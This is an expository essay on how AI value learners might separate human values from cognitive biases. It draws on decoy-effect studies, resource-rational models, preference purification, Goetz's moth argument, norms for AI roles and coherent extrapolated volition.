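Wedell's subjects gained almost nothing by reversing their choices, because the two main gambles were worth nearly the same. The advantage appears only over many choices between options that differ in value. It also depends on where the decoy comes from. The calculation above assumes that all six rankings are equally likely at first. But a shop that wants to sell B can always find something worse to put beside it, so the customer learns nothing about how B compares with A from seeing that B beats D. The probability that B is better than A stays at 1/2, and the habit of favouring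 B helps only the shop.

Howes and colleagues' model does less well at predicting how people respond to attractive options they can see but not choose. It predicts that such an option makes people less likely to choose a similar but inferior option. One study of gambles found this, but studies of consumer products mostly found the opposite. In one of the product studies, 79 of 262 people reliably became more likely to choose the inferior option, 27 became less likely to choose it, as the model predicts, and the rest showed little or no consistent effect.

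Decoys also affect moral choices. Hao and Lewis (2024), in *Ethical choice reversals*, turned Wedell's gambles into plans for rescuing people after a natural disaster, keeping the same probabilities and values. The pattern of reversals was almost identical. Other dilemmas, including some without numbers, also produced reversals to varying degrees. Hao and Lewis suggest that good decision-making under limits may explain these results too. That explanation is harder to check for moral choices than for gambles, where anyone can calculate the expected winnings. People disagree about how to trade off different groups' interests, so there may be no correct value for a noisy judgement to estimate.

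A value learner that uses the standard model of noisy choice will misinterpret these reversals. In that model, the odds of choosing A over B depend only on A and B, so the learner has to infer that adding a decoy changed what the person wants. If Howes and colleagues are right, the person still wants the same thing and has only learned something about the options.

### Building the limits into a value learner

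*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recommends that value learners assume people are resource-rational. A designer who gives the machine a list of known biases may leave out important ones. A machine that starts from people's limits on time and memory can work out which errors to expect, and researchers can test whether people make them. The machine can also learn from failed plans and give more weight to choices people made after longer thought.

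In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) tried to recover people's own decision rules from their choices. Participants saw pairs of patients and decided which should get a donated kidney. In earlier interviews, some people said they cared only about whether a patient had any dependents, not how many. Others simply counted how many features favoured each patient.

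The model first converts each feature into a score, and one feature can affect how the model scores another. For some participants, one dependent and three dependents might both score 1. The model then adds up each patient's scores and turns the difference between the totals into a probability of choosing the first patient.

The researchers fitted a separate model to each of 55 participants in two studies and tested it on choices it had not seen.

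| Method | First study (15 people) | Second study (40 people) | Simulated people with known rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Weighted sum of features (logistic regression) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

For real people, the two-stage model predicted choices hardly better than a simple weighted sum. Its main advantage is that it can show how someone seems to decide. One participant mostly ignored past crimes and treated patients with one or more dependents roughly the same, however many they had. The years a patient would gain from the transplant mattered to this participant only if the patient had no dependents. The weighted sum missed both the threshold at one dependent and the connection between dependents and years gained.

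A designer would still need to know why this participant did not count dependents. The participant may believe that a parent of three has no stronger claim than a parent of one. Or counting may have seemed like too much work for a quick questionnaire, in which case a machine with plenty of time should count them. The model gives the same scores in both cases, but asking the participant to decide again with more time would help distinguish them.

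The model also assumes that the order in which people see two patients makes no difference, and it cannot represent circular preferences. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that people break these rules. They ask whether a machine built this way would follow the process people use or an idealised version of it.

### Costs that fit any behaviour

If researchers can choose the costs freely, they can make almost any behaviour look rational. The shopper who holds out for an 8 may value each point at 5 and each look at −1, but someone who values each point at 1 and each look at −0.2 would behave exactly the same way. Howes and Richard Lewis, who support the general approach, warn in a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths' article that freedom in specifying the costs could cancel out much of the method's benefit. They call for separate theories of what effort costs.

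Experiments can help by changing the costs. Suppose we charge both shoppers an extra fee of 1 per look. The one who cares a lot about offers should now stop at about 7.2, and the other at about 5.1. If neither changes their behaviour, the cost of looking probably doesn't explain when they stop, or they are following a habit they have not yet adjusted.

Tests of this kind can show that people fall short of the best decisions their limits allow. In some experiments, subjects earned points for judging quickly and accurately whether more dots were moving left or right. They collected more evidence than the best trade-off between speed and accuracy required, although psychologists often say that people decide too hastily. Lieder and Griffiths present their theory mainly as a way to generate hypotheses about the mind, and do not claim that people are perfectly resource-rational.

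Even a resource-rational person would make mistakes. Deciding how long to think also takes thought, and deciding how long to spend on that decision takes more, so the person eventually has to rely on a fixed rule. Lieder and Griffiths expect such a person to be sometimes too impulsive and sometimes too slow to stop thinking. A procedure can be the best available on average and still give the wrong answer in the case where a machine has to act.

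### Old rules in new surroundings

A rule that suited a past environment may also fail regularly in the present one. Imagining extreme outcomes too often may have worked well when people heard only about events near them. Today the news is full of disasters from around the world, so the same habit can badly distort their estimates. Works in Progress gives another possible example. Chimpanzees given peanut butter or juice were reluctant to swap one for the other, but they showed no such reluctance with toys. The researchers suggested that holding on to food evolved because trading was risky. A person who can return a purchase for a refund has less reason to be cautious.

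Experience does not always correct a bad rule. Someone who has one terrible meal at a good restaurant may never go back and so never learn that the meal was unusual. Bhui and colleagues call environments "wicked" when feedback is missing, late or misleading. A machine that assumes people have adapted well to such an environment will copy their mistakes.

### Good procedures for bad goals

Pursuing a goal efficiently does not make the goal worth having. A smoker may have an excellent method for finding the cheapest cigarettes and still want to quit. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* makes a similar point about expected utility theory, which provides no standard for judging whether preferences are acceptable.

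In another commentary on Lieder and Griffiths, Kalbach accuses them of inferring how people ought to think from how evolution shaped them to think. Kalbach's example is Timon, the meerkat in *The Lion King*, who believes that stars are fireflies stuck in the sky. Kalbach argues that resource rationality would rank Timon above Galileo, because Timon's belief takes little effort and does him no harm. Lieder and Griffiths reply that the ranking depends on what Timon and Galileo each want, and that thousands of hours of astronomy can be the best use of a limited mind for someone who values knowledge above everything else.

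This answers the objection that the theory always favours easy beliefs, but the theory still does not determine which goals to choose. A machine could show that a habit made excellent use of our ancestors' limited brains without establishing whether anyone today wants the habit's results.

### The effort of leaving nuts alone

The second view can explain the behaviour of Thaler's guests without treating it as a mistake. Suppose that keeping an appetite for dinner is worth 5 units of effort to one guest, and that leaving the nuts alone takes 0.2 units each time the guest notices them. If the guest notices them 30 times, resisting takes 6 units in total, which is more than the appetite is worth. The guest therefore eats the nuts, but is glad when Thaler takes the bowl away, because keeping the appetite no longer takes any effort.

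Another guest values the appetite at 8 and would have resisted, ending up with 8 − 6 = 2. Without the bowl, this guest gets 8. Under the first view, it was unclear what a machine should do for a guest like this. On the second view, the effort of resisting is a real loss, so a machine should move the bowl for both guests.

These costs are invented, and different costs could explain a guest who ate nothing and resented losing the bowl. Better evidence would come from testing whether guests follow the conversation less well when nuts are in view, as we would expect if resisting the nuts takes attention.

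Limited attention also doesn't explain why the nuts are tempting. If Samuelson and Swinkels are right that the temptation guarded against famine, it is a rule that no longer suits people's surroundings.

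## Third view: no coherent preferences lie beneath the biases

The first two views disagree about how often Thaler's guests made mistakes, but both assume that each guest wanted something definite, which a machine could identify by allowing for temptation or for the effort of resisting it. On the third view, the guests may have had no definite preference. A guest wants nuts when the bowl is on the table and is happy without them when it is in the pantry, and no further fact settles whether the guest really wants them.

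### Values, procedures and surroundings

In the LessWrong essay *Only humans can have human values*, Phil Goetz blames the search for true preferences on a bad analogy with geometry. In geometry, all the content is in the propositions, and it doesn't matter how someone derives them. The analogy suggests that the brain stores values as statements, such as "sweet food is good", and that reasoning only works out how to satisfy them. An engineer could then copy the statements into a machine, give it better reasoning, and say it had the same values. Goetz replies that no brain separates statements from procedures in this way.

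His simplest example is a moth that steers by keeping the moon at a constant angle. (Biologists dispute this explanation, but Goetz thinks other explanations would support his argument equally well.) The moon is so far away that its direction hardly changes as the moth moves, so the rule produces a straight path. The direction of a nearby lamp does change as the moth moves, so a moth that keeps the lamp at a right angle will circle it. The steering rule fits the description that the moth wants to fly straight and mistakes the lamp for the moon, but it also fits the descriptions that the moth likes circling lamps, or that it has no beliefs or wants at all, only a reflex.

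Goetz concludes that a value consists of knowledge, procedures and environment, and that changing any of them changes the value. The moth's rule, for example, only amounts to a preference for straight flight where there are no lamps.

The same difficulty arises with people. Goetz retells a possibly true story about a psychology professor who paced while lecturing. His students agreed to look interested when he moved to the left and bored when he moved to the right. By the end of the semester he was giving whole lectures from the front left corner, and was surprised when they asked him why. Perhaps he had a bias towards the left, or a preference for attentive students, or a preference that turned into a bias the next semester, when he had a new class. "Take your pick - there's no right answer," Goetz writes. The story counts against inferring people's values from what they say they want, because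 the professor would never have mentioned the corner, even though standing there got him the attention he liked.

### Two simple rules and the cases that break them

One possible rule for separating values from biases is to judge by the purpose a desire evolved to serve, and to treat whatever fails to serve that purpose as an error. Another is to judge by the desire itself, whatever its origin. Goetz tests both rules on the same cases.

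| Case | Going by the evolved purpose | Going by the desire itself | What Goetz takes most readers to think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex with contraception | An error, since it produces no children | A value | A value |
| Craving sugar, fat and salt | An error where it leads to poor nutrition | A value | An error |
| Fear of snakes, in a world full of friendly robot snakes | An error, since the robots are harmless | A value, so the robots should go | An error |
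| Enjoyment of violence | An error, left over from protecting the tribe | A value | An error |

Contraception is a counterexample to the first rule, because few people think that couples who use it have misunderstood what they want. The other three cases are counterexamples to the second, and Goetz adds a more uncomfortable one. Children with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that reduces fear of strangers, show less racial stereotyping than other children. He takes this as a hint that racism is partly an evolved preference. If so, following the second rule would mean preserving it.

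Readers who agree on all the answers might be following some better rule that nobody has put into words. Goetz thinks they agree only because they live in similar societies. Catholic teaching judges sex by its purpose and condemns contraception. Homer's Greeks admired skill at violence, and in the *Iliad* Hector hopes his son will bring home the bloodstained spoils of a man he has killed. On Goetz's account, the brain reduces conflicts among a person's many preferences until they settle into a stable arrangement. Many arrangements are stable, and people who hold one find its answers obvious. Some of his history is careless, such as the suggestion that men fought the First World War for fun, but his argument requires only that consistent people in different societies would fill in the last column differently.

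Goetz argues that more observation would not help. Suppose one theory is that people want to avoid snakes, and another is that they want to avoid venomous animals. Our ancestors' behaviour would have fitted both about equally well. The theories make different predictions once the robots arrive, but someone who runs away from a robot doesn't refute the second theory, because the running can be counted as an error. The same doubt arises in every new case, and settling it in one case gives no information about the others.

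*Human errors, human values*, Goetz's other essay on the subject, discusses a question about adding up harms. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked whether it is worse for one person to suffer 50 years of torture or for an unimaginably large number of people each to get a barely noticeable speck of dust in the eye. Most people prefer the specks. Yudkowsky considers this an error because small harms add up. If the torture is a trillion times as bad as one speck, then a trillion and one specks are worse than the torture. Some readers answered that human values round tiny harms down to zero, so any number of specks still adds up to zero. Others appealed to fairness, since the torture concentrates all the harm on one person. But even if we heavily penalise concentration by squaring each person's harm before adding, the specks are worse once there are more than a trillion trillion of them,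 and Yudkowsky's number is far larger. Rounding to zero would justify the popular answer, but someone still has to decide whether the rounding is a value or a mistake.

Goetz demands a general procedure for such decisions, and in the comments he says there are two tasks, finding it and convincing most other people that it is correct. He also thinks people must first agree to judge acts only by the total welfare they produce, and agree on how to add it up. This would settle some of the hardest cases in advance. For example, someone who refuses to push one person in front of a trolley to save five rejects that way of judging acts, so under the procedure the refusal could never count as expressing a value.

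Goetz's argument from the moth also proves less than the title of his essay suggests. Even if the boundary between values and procedures is blurred, some cases can still fall clearly on one side, and he grants that most of the biases psychologists have described are wide-ranging and have little to do with values. He concludes only that the more a machine and its surroundings differ from a human and a human's surroundings, the greater the number of value systems consistent with what humans value now.

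A reader posting as wuwei defended treating the desire itself as the value. Wuwei argued that people value sweet tastes rather than sugar itself, which is why many enjoy diet cola almost as much as regular cola. People also value their health, which can outweigh the taste, so treating the taste as a value does not commit anyone to a bad diet. Goetz objected that a machine with human values would then have to like sweet things too. Another reader replied that the machine would only need to want people to enjoy them.

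The reply works for sugar if people give taste and health fairly steady weights. In a field experiment by the psychologists Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, the weights changed. Workers chose a free snack, such as an apple or a Mars bar, to be delivered at a set time a week later. Some chose just after lunch and others in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier. For the same delivery time, those who chose in the late afternoon were more likely to pick something unhealthy, although their hunger then had no effect on how hungry they would be a week later.

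### The rational agent inside the shell

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, use the snack experiment against the economists who defend the first view. They use the term "preference purification" for attempts to reconstruct what people would choose if nothing distorted their reasoning. They argue that this approach treats a human being as a rational agent inside a psychological shell. Hunger, habit and inattention belong to the shell, while the agent has coherent preferences and the authority to say what is good for the person. Psychologists can describe how the shell works, but the economists never explain how the agent reasons or why its preferences should be coherent.

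The workers' choices were inconsistent, since the time of day gave them no good reason to choose differently. But this doesn't make the apple right and the Mars bar wrong. Infante and colleagues see the same problem in an experiment with coffee mugs. Some students chose between a mug and various sums of money, and their median valuation of the mug was $3.12. Others first received a mug as a gift and then said whether they would sell it back at various prices. Their median was $7.12, although both groups could leave with the same things.

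The sellers' valuation of $7.12 is 2.28 times the choosers' $3.12. A purifier could assume that people give losses too much weight and divide the sellers' valuation by 2.28, or could equally assume that people give gains too little weight and multiply the choosers' valuation by 2.28. Either correction makes the answers consistent, and the axioms of rational choice give no reason to prefer one over the other.

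This matters when someone has to decide for a person who cannot be asked. Infante and colleagues describe a proposal for a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about risky treatments. The patient's answers don't fit expected utility theory, so the doctor would estimate how far the patient exaggerates losses and misjudges probabilities, set both distortions to zero, and choose by the corrected preferences. This assumes that the exaggerated fear of loss was a fault in the measurement rather than something the patient cared about.

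Better reasoning may not remove the inconsistencies by itself. Thaler and Sunstein describe a perfect reasoner as someone with Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's willpower. Infante and colleagues call him SuperReasoner and suppose that he is otherwise like Joe, an ordinary man who takes whatever food the cafeteria displays most prominently. They ask whether the position of the cream cake would still affect SuperReasoner's choice. It might, because seeing the cake can make Joe want it without making him believe anything false about it, so there may be no faulty reasoning to correct.

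Proponents of this view accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. Energy companies in some markets sell the same product under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Nearly everyone would rather pay less for the same gas, so we can rank the tariffs by price without consulting the customer's judgement, but there is no such ranking for apples and Mars bars.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification against the objection that it needs an inner agent. ("Econ" is a nickname for the perfectly rational person of economics textbooks.) The paper distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. Purified preferences could then be a repaired version of the preferences a person has, with no inner agent doing the reasoning. This avoids the implausible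 psychology but doesn't tell us which repair to make. A student who values a mug at both $3.12 and $7.12 could settle on either figure or on one in between.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, another target of the criticism, holds that satisfying people's preferences is not the same as making them better off. In his view, preferences are usually good evidence of well-being because people tend to know what is good for them, but they are weaker evidence when a known bias has affected the choice. Infante and colleagues acknowledge in a reply, *On the Econ within* (2016), that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they attack. His position can hold even if preferences are incoherent, since evidence can conflict even when there is a fact about what is good for a person. But it then needs a separate account of what well-being is, and so would a value learner.

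### Errors that people can check

Mistakes about probability are the clearest problem for the view that all biases might be values. One reader of *Human errors, human values* mentions cancer tests that sometimes give false alarms. Suppose that 10 people in 1,000 have the disease, and the test detects 9 of them but also gives a false alarm for 99 of the 990 healthy people. Only 9 of the 108 people with a positive result are ill, or one in twelve. Many people would guess that a patient with a positive result is almost certainly ill, but they can count the cases, see that the guess is wrong, and correct it without losing anything they care about.

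Goetz's theory allows for this. He distinguishes systems of belief that we can test against something outside them, as in science, from systems that can only be more or less consistent. Beliefs about disease can be tested, like beliefs about energy bills. The reply therefore limits the third view without refuting it. A patient who learns that the risk is one in twelve may still dread the disease enough to want an operation that the doctor thinks excessive, and counting cases will not show whether the dread is excessive.

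Another commenter on the same essay proposes using symmetry to separate values from errors. If two situations are alike in every way that matters, any systematic difference in our reactions to them is an error, and we should choose one reaction for both. By this test, someone who would push a person in front of a trolley but not in front of a subway train has made a mistake. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar symmetry when he asked people to design a society without knowing which member they would be. One reader applied this idea to the trolley case and preferred to live among people who push, because a person equally likely to be any of the six people involved survives with probability 5/6 if the rule is to push and 1/6 if it is not.

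The test then moves to a harder case, in which a surgeon could kill a healthy traveller and use the organs to save five patients. The numbers are the same as before, but some readers who would push the man off the bridge balked at this. Either these readers are inconsistent or the cases differ in a way that matters. Several readers found a difference, which is that people would stay away from hospitals if surgeons did such things.

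Symmetry is useful for this kind of work because it forces people to give a reason or change an answer. But people have to judge which cases are alike, and the commenter who proposed the test admits that it involves ranking symmetries against intuitions. Utilitarians give priority to the likeness between pushing a man and flipping a switch, while their opponents give priority to the feeling that pushing is wrong. Even when everyone agrees that two cases are alike, the test doesn't determine which reaction people should revise. If the students agreed that choosing a mug and declining to sell one are very similar decisions, they would still have to pick a price.

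The third view also seems to rule out self-improvement. Goetz himself points out that if the desires people have now always count as their values, then their present selves are perfect by definition. And if changing someone's procedures changes their values, a course in statistics gives the student different values.

A defender can answer that people's desires conflict, and that some desires are about their own habits. A person who jumps to conclusions may care more about the truth than about a quick answer, and may work hard to change. Someone who holds the third view can approve of this change, but cannot say that the person has discovered what they wanted all along. This makes it hard to explain how a good education differs from skilful manipulation, since both rearrange a person's preferences. The defender could point out that the student signed up for the course, but people's willingness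 to sign up also depends on how and when someone asks them.

### Opportunity in place of preference

If people have no coherent preferences to satisfy, economists need another way to judge whether a policy is good for them. Thoma (2020) explains that economists could remain humble about what is good for others by relying on people's own choices, but that this is harder when those choices form no consistent ranking.

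In *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004), which Infante and colleagues cite, Sugden proposes judging arrangements by what they leave people free to choose, rather than by ranking outcomes according to people's preferences. If one set of options contains everything in another set and something more, it offers more opportunity and is better for the person. A café that serves tea, coffee and juice is better in this sense than one that serves only tea and coffee. This comparison doesn't require knowing what the customer likes, or whether the customer will like the same thing tomorrow. Sugden asks people to treat their past and future choices as their own, even those they would not make now.

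In *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, a review of Sugden's book, Collins describes the larger project behind the criterion as an attempt to replace utilitarianism with contractarianism as the moral basis of economics. A contractarian economist addresses people directly and looks for arrangements that each could accept for their own benefit, whereas a utilitarian advises a planner who wants to maximise welfare.

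The opportunity criterion sets a high bar for taking away people's options but does little to rule out exploiting them. Someone who loses money to a money pump was free to refuse every trade, so the criterion gives little reason to object. It also cannot rank a café that serves tea and coffee against one that serves juice and milk, because neither menu contains the other. Nor does it help the doctor who must choose for an unconscious patient, and a machine that acts for people will often be in the same position.

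### Norms for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, proposes a standard for such machines. They argue that people construct preferences from more basic reasons and values when they need to choose. A person first judges the options by separate criteria, such as beauty, health or honesty, then weighs these judgements against one another where possible, and finally decides. Preferences form only at the second step, and they can vary with context because the weighing does. Sometimes the weighing fails. Someone choosing between a democracy where they risk poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom may find neither option better, yet not find them equally good.

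Preferences are then useful evidence about values but a poor target for a machine. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest aligning each AI system with the norms that suit its social role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should behave as a good assistant would. They argue that developers already do something like this under another name. When developers train a language model on human feedback, they usually ask raters to apply a standard for assistants, such as which answer is more helpful or less harmful, rather than to pick the answer they would personally enjoy.

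In the paper's description, a good assistant stays uncertain about what a person values and avoids applying conclusions from one context to another. When a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options and lets them decide. It gives weight to the values behind a request, which can matter more than the request, and it may refuse to help someone harm others.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the people a system affects should agree on its norms, and that adding up preferences is not enough. For example, if developers asked users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, most might say yes. Adding up their answers would favour copying, but the copyright holders could reasonably object, and a fair agreement might give them a veto. The researchers also think people will agree on norms more easily than on one scale for comparing everybody's preferences.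 Where people can't agree, and a system has little effect on outsiders, each group can run its own. Where a system could do serious harm to others, the researchers hope negotiation will at least produce minimal safety standards.

Negotiating every norm would take far too long. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) therefore proposes that AI systems approximate an ideal contract, the one rational negotiators would reach with perfect information and unlimited time, as well as their own time and computing power allow. It cites evidence that people also use a range of shortcuts to estimate what others would accept. This applies the second view's idea of the best use of limited resources to agreements between people. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) widens the aim from AI systems to the institutions around them and calls for "thick" models of value. A thick concept,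 such as honesty or health, both describes and praises something, whereas a preference only ranks one option above another.

### Whether norms escape the problem

The biases that affected how people priced the mugs could also affect how they negotiate norms. In the experiments by Hao and Lewis, adding an inferior rescue plan reversed people's choice between two others, and an inferior draft of a rule could presumably do the same in a negotiation. The outcome might also depend on the order of the agenda, or on whether a proposal seems to take something away from people or offer them something. Whoever arranged the discussion would then have some influence over which norms people agreed on, much as the cafeteria manager influences people's dessert choices.

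Proponents can idealise the agreement to avoid this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow norms that people would hypothetically accept, and the resource-rational version defines the ideal agreement as the one that negotiators without human limits would reach. But these negotiators look much like SuperReasoner, and we need to know what they want to work out what they would sign. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* assumes in a footnote that the contract maximises mutual benefit, measured by the parties' preferences or welfare. This measure is unavailable if the parties have no coherent preferences, and we still have to find those preferences if they exist.

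The problem also arises within the role of assistant, because, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say, an assistant still has to learn what each user prefers. They suggest that it might dissuade an angry user from acting against "their better nature", which assumes that the user's real preferences are the ones they have when calm. They admit that nobody has a clear way to tell legitimate changes in a person's values from illegitimate ones. Other writers, such as Yudkowsky in his proposal of coherent extrapolated volition, would go by what people would want after further thought, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that anyone can put such an abstract principle into practice.

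Norms still have an advantage that doesn't depend on idealisation. Drivers can agree to keep to the right without sharing a view about what makes life good or having a deep preference for the right-hand side. A norm can also settle what to do when a person's preferences conflict, for example by requiring the machine to ask first and to make only changes that the person can undo. An actual agreement is also public, so people can read it, complain about it and renegotiate it, which they cannot do with a machine's theory of their hidden preferences. But the agreement's authority comes from its fairness, and judging fairness means deciding which pressures on the parties' choices to disregard. That is a smaller task than finding everyone's true utility function, but it is of the same kind.

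### A good host

On the third view, Thaler changed his guests' surroundings when he took away the bowl of nuts, and Goetz counts those surroundings as part of what the guests value. The guests who thanked him were responding to a room without nuts, so removing the bowl did not reveal what they had wanted all along. They were sincere both when they reached for the bowl and when they thanked him.

By Sugden's criterion, Thaler did less good than his guests thought, because he took an option away from them. But some guests were glad because the option was gone, and their relief is hard to explain with a standard that always counts more options as better.

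A machine following the norms of a good host could offer to take the bowl away and leave it if anyone objected. It would not need a theory of the guests' true preferences, but the norms would have to specify when to make the offer, and in this case the timing may well determine the answer. Guests who are asked before the nuts arrive may tell the machine to keep the nuts in the kitchen, while the same guests may ask for another minute once they are eating.

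## Fourth view: reflection or evolutionary history can sort values from errors

If guests turn down nuts before dinner but ask for another minute once they are eating them, the fourth view is that one answer can be better than the other and that there is a procedure for finding out which. On the third view, there is nothing more to discover. Some supporters of the fourth view would ask what the guests would say if they knew more and had thought for longer. Others would look at what the craving and the restraint did for our ancestors.

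### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) describes a man called Fred choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would not help him. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his "volition".

Coherent extrapolated volition applies this idea to everyone alive. A very powerful AI system would predict what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they want to be, and had spent longer maturing together. It would act on those wishes where they agree.

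| Condition | Example from the essay | What it might change for a dinner guest |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing more | Fred learns which box holds the diamond | The guest learns that dinner is ten minutes away |
| Thinking faster | Someone with an elaborate plan for getting a banana finds a simple one after another week's thought | The guest works out that twenty more nuts will spoil the main course |
| Being more the person one wishes to be | Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but hopes to outgrow hatred | The guest no longer feels drawn to food just because it is in sight |
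| Having grown up further together | People develop through contact with others, and not alone in a padded cell | The guest hears how the others deal with the same temptation |

Some predictions would be less reliable than others, and Yudkowsky names three problems. "Spread" is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when someone would not want the banana if they got it but would complain if they didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Fred would accept box B after one sentence of explanation, but he might need years of education to see the point of some of his other extrapolated wishes.

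The system should do less as these problems grow, and distant wishes should count more as reasons to prevent something than as reasons to do it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves would place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we cannot follow. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. He was still revising the proposal as he wrote, and he describes the essay as obsolete after two days.

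Philosophers had already proposed that what is good for a person depends on what a fully informed, clear-thinking version of that person would want. In an ideal-adviser theory, this version recommends what the actual person should have, which may differ from what it would choose for itself. An adviser with perfect self-control could be content to sit beside a bowl of cashews but still tell the actual person, who has less self-control, to have it removed.

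*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the general form of these theories. They hold that something is valuable for a person because the person would favour it after some improvement, such as gaining full information or losing their biases. On this account, the improved person's attitude makes the thing valuable, so the person is not detecting a value it already had.

Theories like this explain how people can be wrong about their own values. In one of Carlsmith's cases, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unfeeling robot, and he would stop caring if he knew. In another, Denny is about to buy a grand piano instead of giving $10,000 to a malaria charity. He already knows that the money would save lives, but he would donate it if he imagined those lives more vividly. Learning a fact is enough to correct Alfred, but to correct Denny, we have to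 assume that vivid imagination improves his judgment and decide how vividly he should also imagine the piano.

### The mind that does the reflecting

People reflect with the minds that evolution gave them. Suppose the guest who gives in to temptation in Samuelson and Swinkels's model learns that their estimates of the chance of success are exactly right. Leaving visible nuts uneaten would still be uncomfortable, because that feeling does not rest on a false belief. The guest would keep eating even with more knowledge and faster thinking. Only the condition about being the person one wishes to be can remove the temptation.

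That condition favors one desire over another. Carlsmith describes Harriet, who wants a co-worker to fail and wishes she did not want this. Most people would side with her wish, but both are desires, and Carlsmith asks why a desire about desires should automatically take priority. The question is harder for the dinner guest, because a wish to be indifferent to food might come from concern for health or from shame about eating in front of thinner people. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of Yudkowsky's proposal, acknowledges that giving people more self-control raises the question of which parts of them should control the others.

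The order in which people reflect on their preferences can matter too. Arbital gives the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Suppose this person learns that the preferences form a circle and decides to repair them by considering one pair at a time, keeping each preference unless it conflicts with those already kept. They will then drop whichever preference they consider last.

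| Pairs considered first | Resulting order | Preference given up |
|---|---|---|
| Onions or pineapple, then pineapple or mushrooms | Onions, pineapple, mushrooms | Mushrooms over onions |
| Pineapple or mushrooms, then mushrooms or onions | Pineapple, mushrooms, onions | Onions over pineapple |
| Mushrooms or onions, then onions or pineapple | Mushrooms, onions, pineapple | Pineapple over mushrooms |

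Each order of reflection gives a consistent ranking, and each topping comes first in one of these rankings. More information about pizza would not help, because the person has made no mistake about any of the toppings. The person's final ranking depends on the order in which they reflect, which is called path dependence.

A more careful person might notice the problem and look for a better way to help, and Arbital suggests several. We could offer the topping the person would pick if all three were available, or the one they would enjoy most. We could let them choose and only make sure the pizza isn't poisonous. Or we could predict what they would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular, and use one of the other methods if the answer depended heavily on how we explained it. These are all sensible ways to treat a friend, but they can result in different pizzas.

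Path dependence is more worrying when reflection changes what a person cares about most. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would do the same to them regards it as brainwashing, but after reading it they would say that it had opened their eyes. Rejecting any influence that would have worked whatever its message would rule out a pattern of pixels that can convince people of anything, but it might not rule out the novel, which may work only because of its message. It would also rule out the attachment people form to whichever town they grow up in, which few would call brainwashing.

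Carlsmith imagines a fully informed version of himself, "galaxy Joe", who has a brain the size of a galaxy and whose ideal world is full of tiny machines that bounce light between them like mirrors. Galaxy Joe cannot explain the appeal to the original Joe, who would rather have a world of happy puppies. If galaxy Joe's attitudes settle what is valuable for Joe, then choosing the puppies is a terrible mistake.

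The philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati raised related objections to full-information theories in the 1990s. Sobel doubted that any one adviser could know what it would be like to live every life a person might lead, because having lived some of them would change what the others felt like. Rosati doubted that someone transformed by so much knowledge would still have the authority to speak for the original person.

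The adviser version of the theory partly answers this. We can ask galaxy Joe what he would want for the ordinary Joe, who likes puppies and can't enjoy the mirrors. We can also give the adviser only the information the choice requires. Advice about cashews, for example, doesn't require having lived as a monk. Yudkowsky's idea of distance also helps, because it gives less weight to advice the person could not understand. These answers work by keeping the adviser close to the person as they are now. But an adviser who stays closer to the person will also share more of their present inconsistencies.

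### Choosing which changes are improvements

Someone has to decide which changes count as learning and which as damage. Carlsmith first asks whether the facts alone could settle this. If people cannot learn what to want for its own sake from incomplete knowledge of the world, they cannot learn it from complete knowledge either. The facts also don't determine whether someone judges better when calm than when passionate.

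Using the methods of reflection that the person already trusts has problems too. People can be as torn about how to reflect as about what to eat, and they can trust bad methods. For example, someone might favour a method that permanently fixes their beliefs before they have learned much. We could object that they wouldn't choose this method if they had thought about it properly, but that again relies on an improved version of the person. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that disagrees about voting systems to settle the disagreement by voting with the best system. A person's approval of a method after using it is also weak evidence that the method is good, because the method can cause the approval, just as anyone who could brainwash a person into caring only about paperclips could probably make them grateful for it.

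Yudkowsky had answered a similar objection in 2004. He agrees that it would be circular to define wisdom by asking what people would think if they were wiser. But he says we can ask how they would define wisdom if they knew more and thought faster, use that definition in a second round, and continue until the answers stop changing. This isn't circular because the first round does not mention wisdom.

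This does not guarantee that everyone ends up with the same values. Someone who trusts first impressions may endorse that habit on first impression, and someone who trusts long deliberation may endorse theirs after deliberating at length, so both stop changing while still relying on different methods. Yudkowsky accepts that different starting points might lead to different stable results, and he does not mind as long as each is a nice place to live. But that condition relies on a judgment about what makes a place nice, which the procedure was supposed to supply.

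The best reply is that most reasonable procedures might agree on what matters most. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible improved selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible. He also thinks he might do better to trust almost any of them, despite their differences, than to act without further reflection. Coherent extrapolated volition relies on this kind of agreement. In Arbital's example, the system protects people from a machine that turns them into paperclips because nearly everyone would want this protection, but it leaves pizza toppings alone because people disagree about them.

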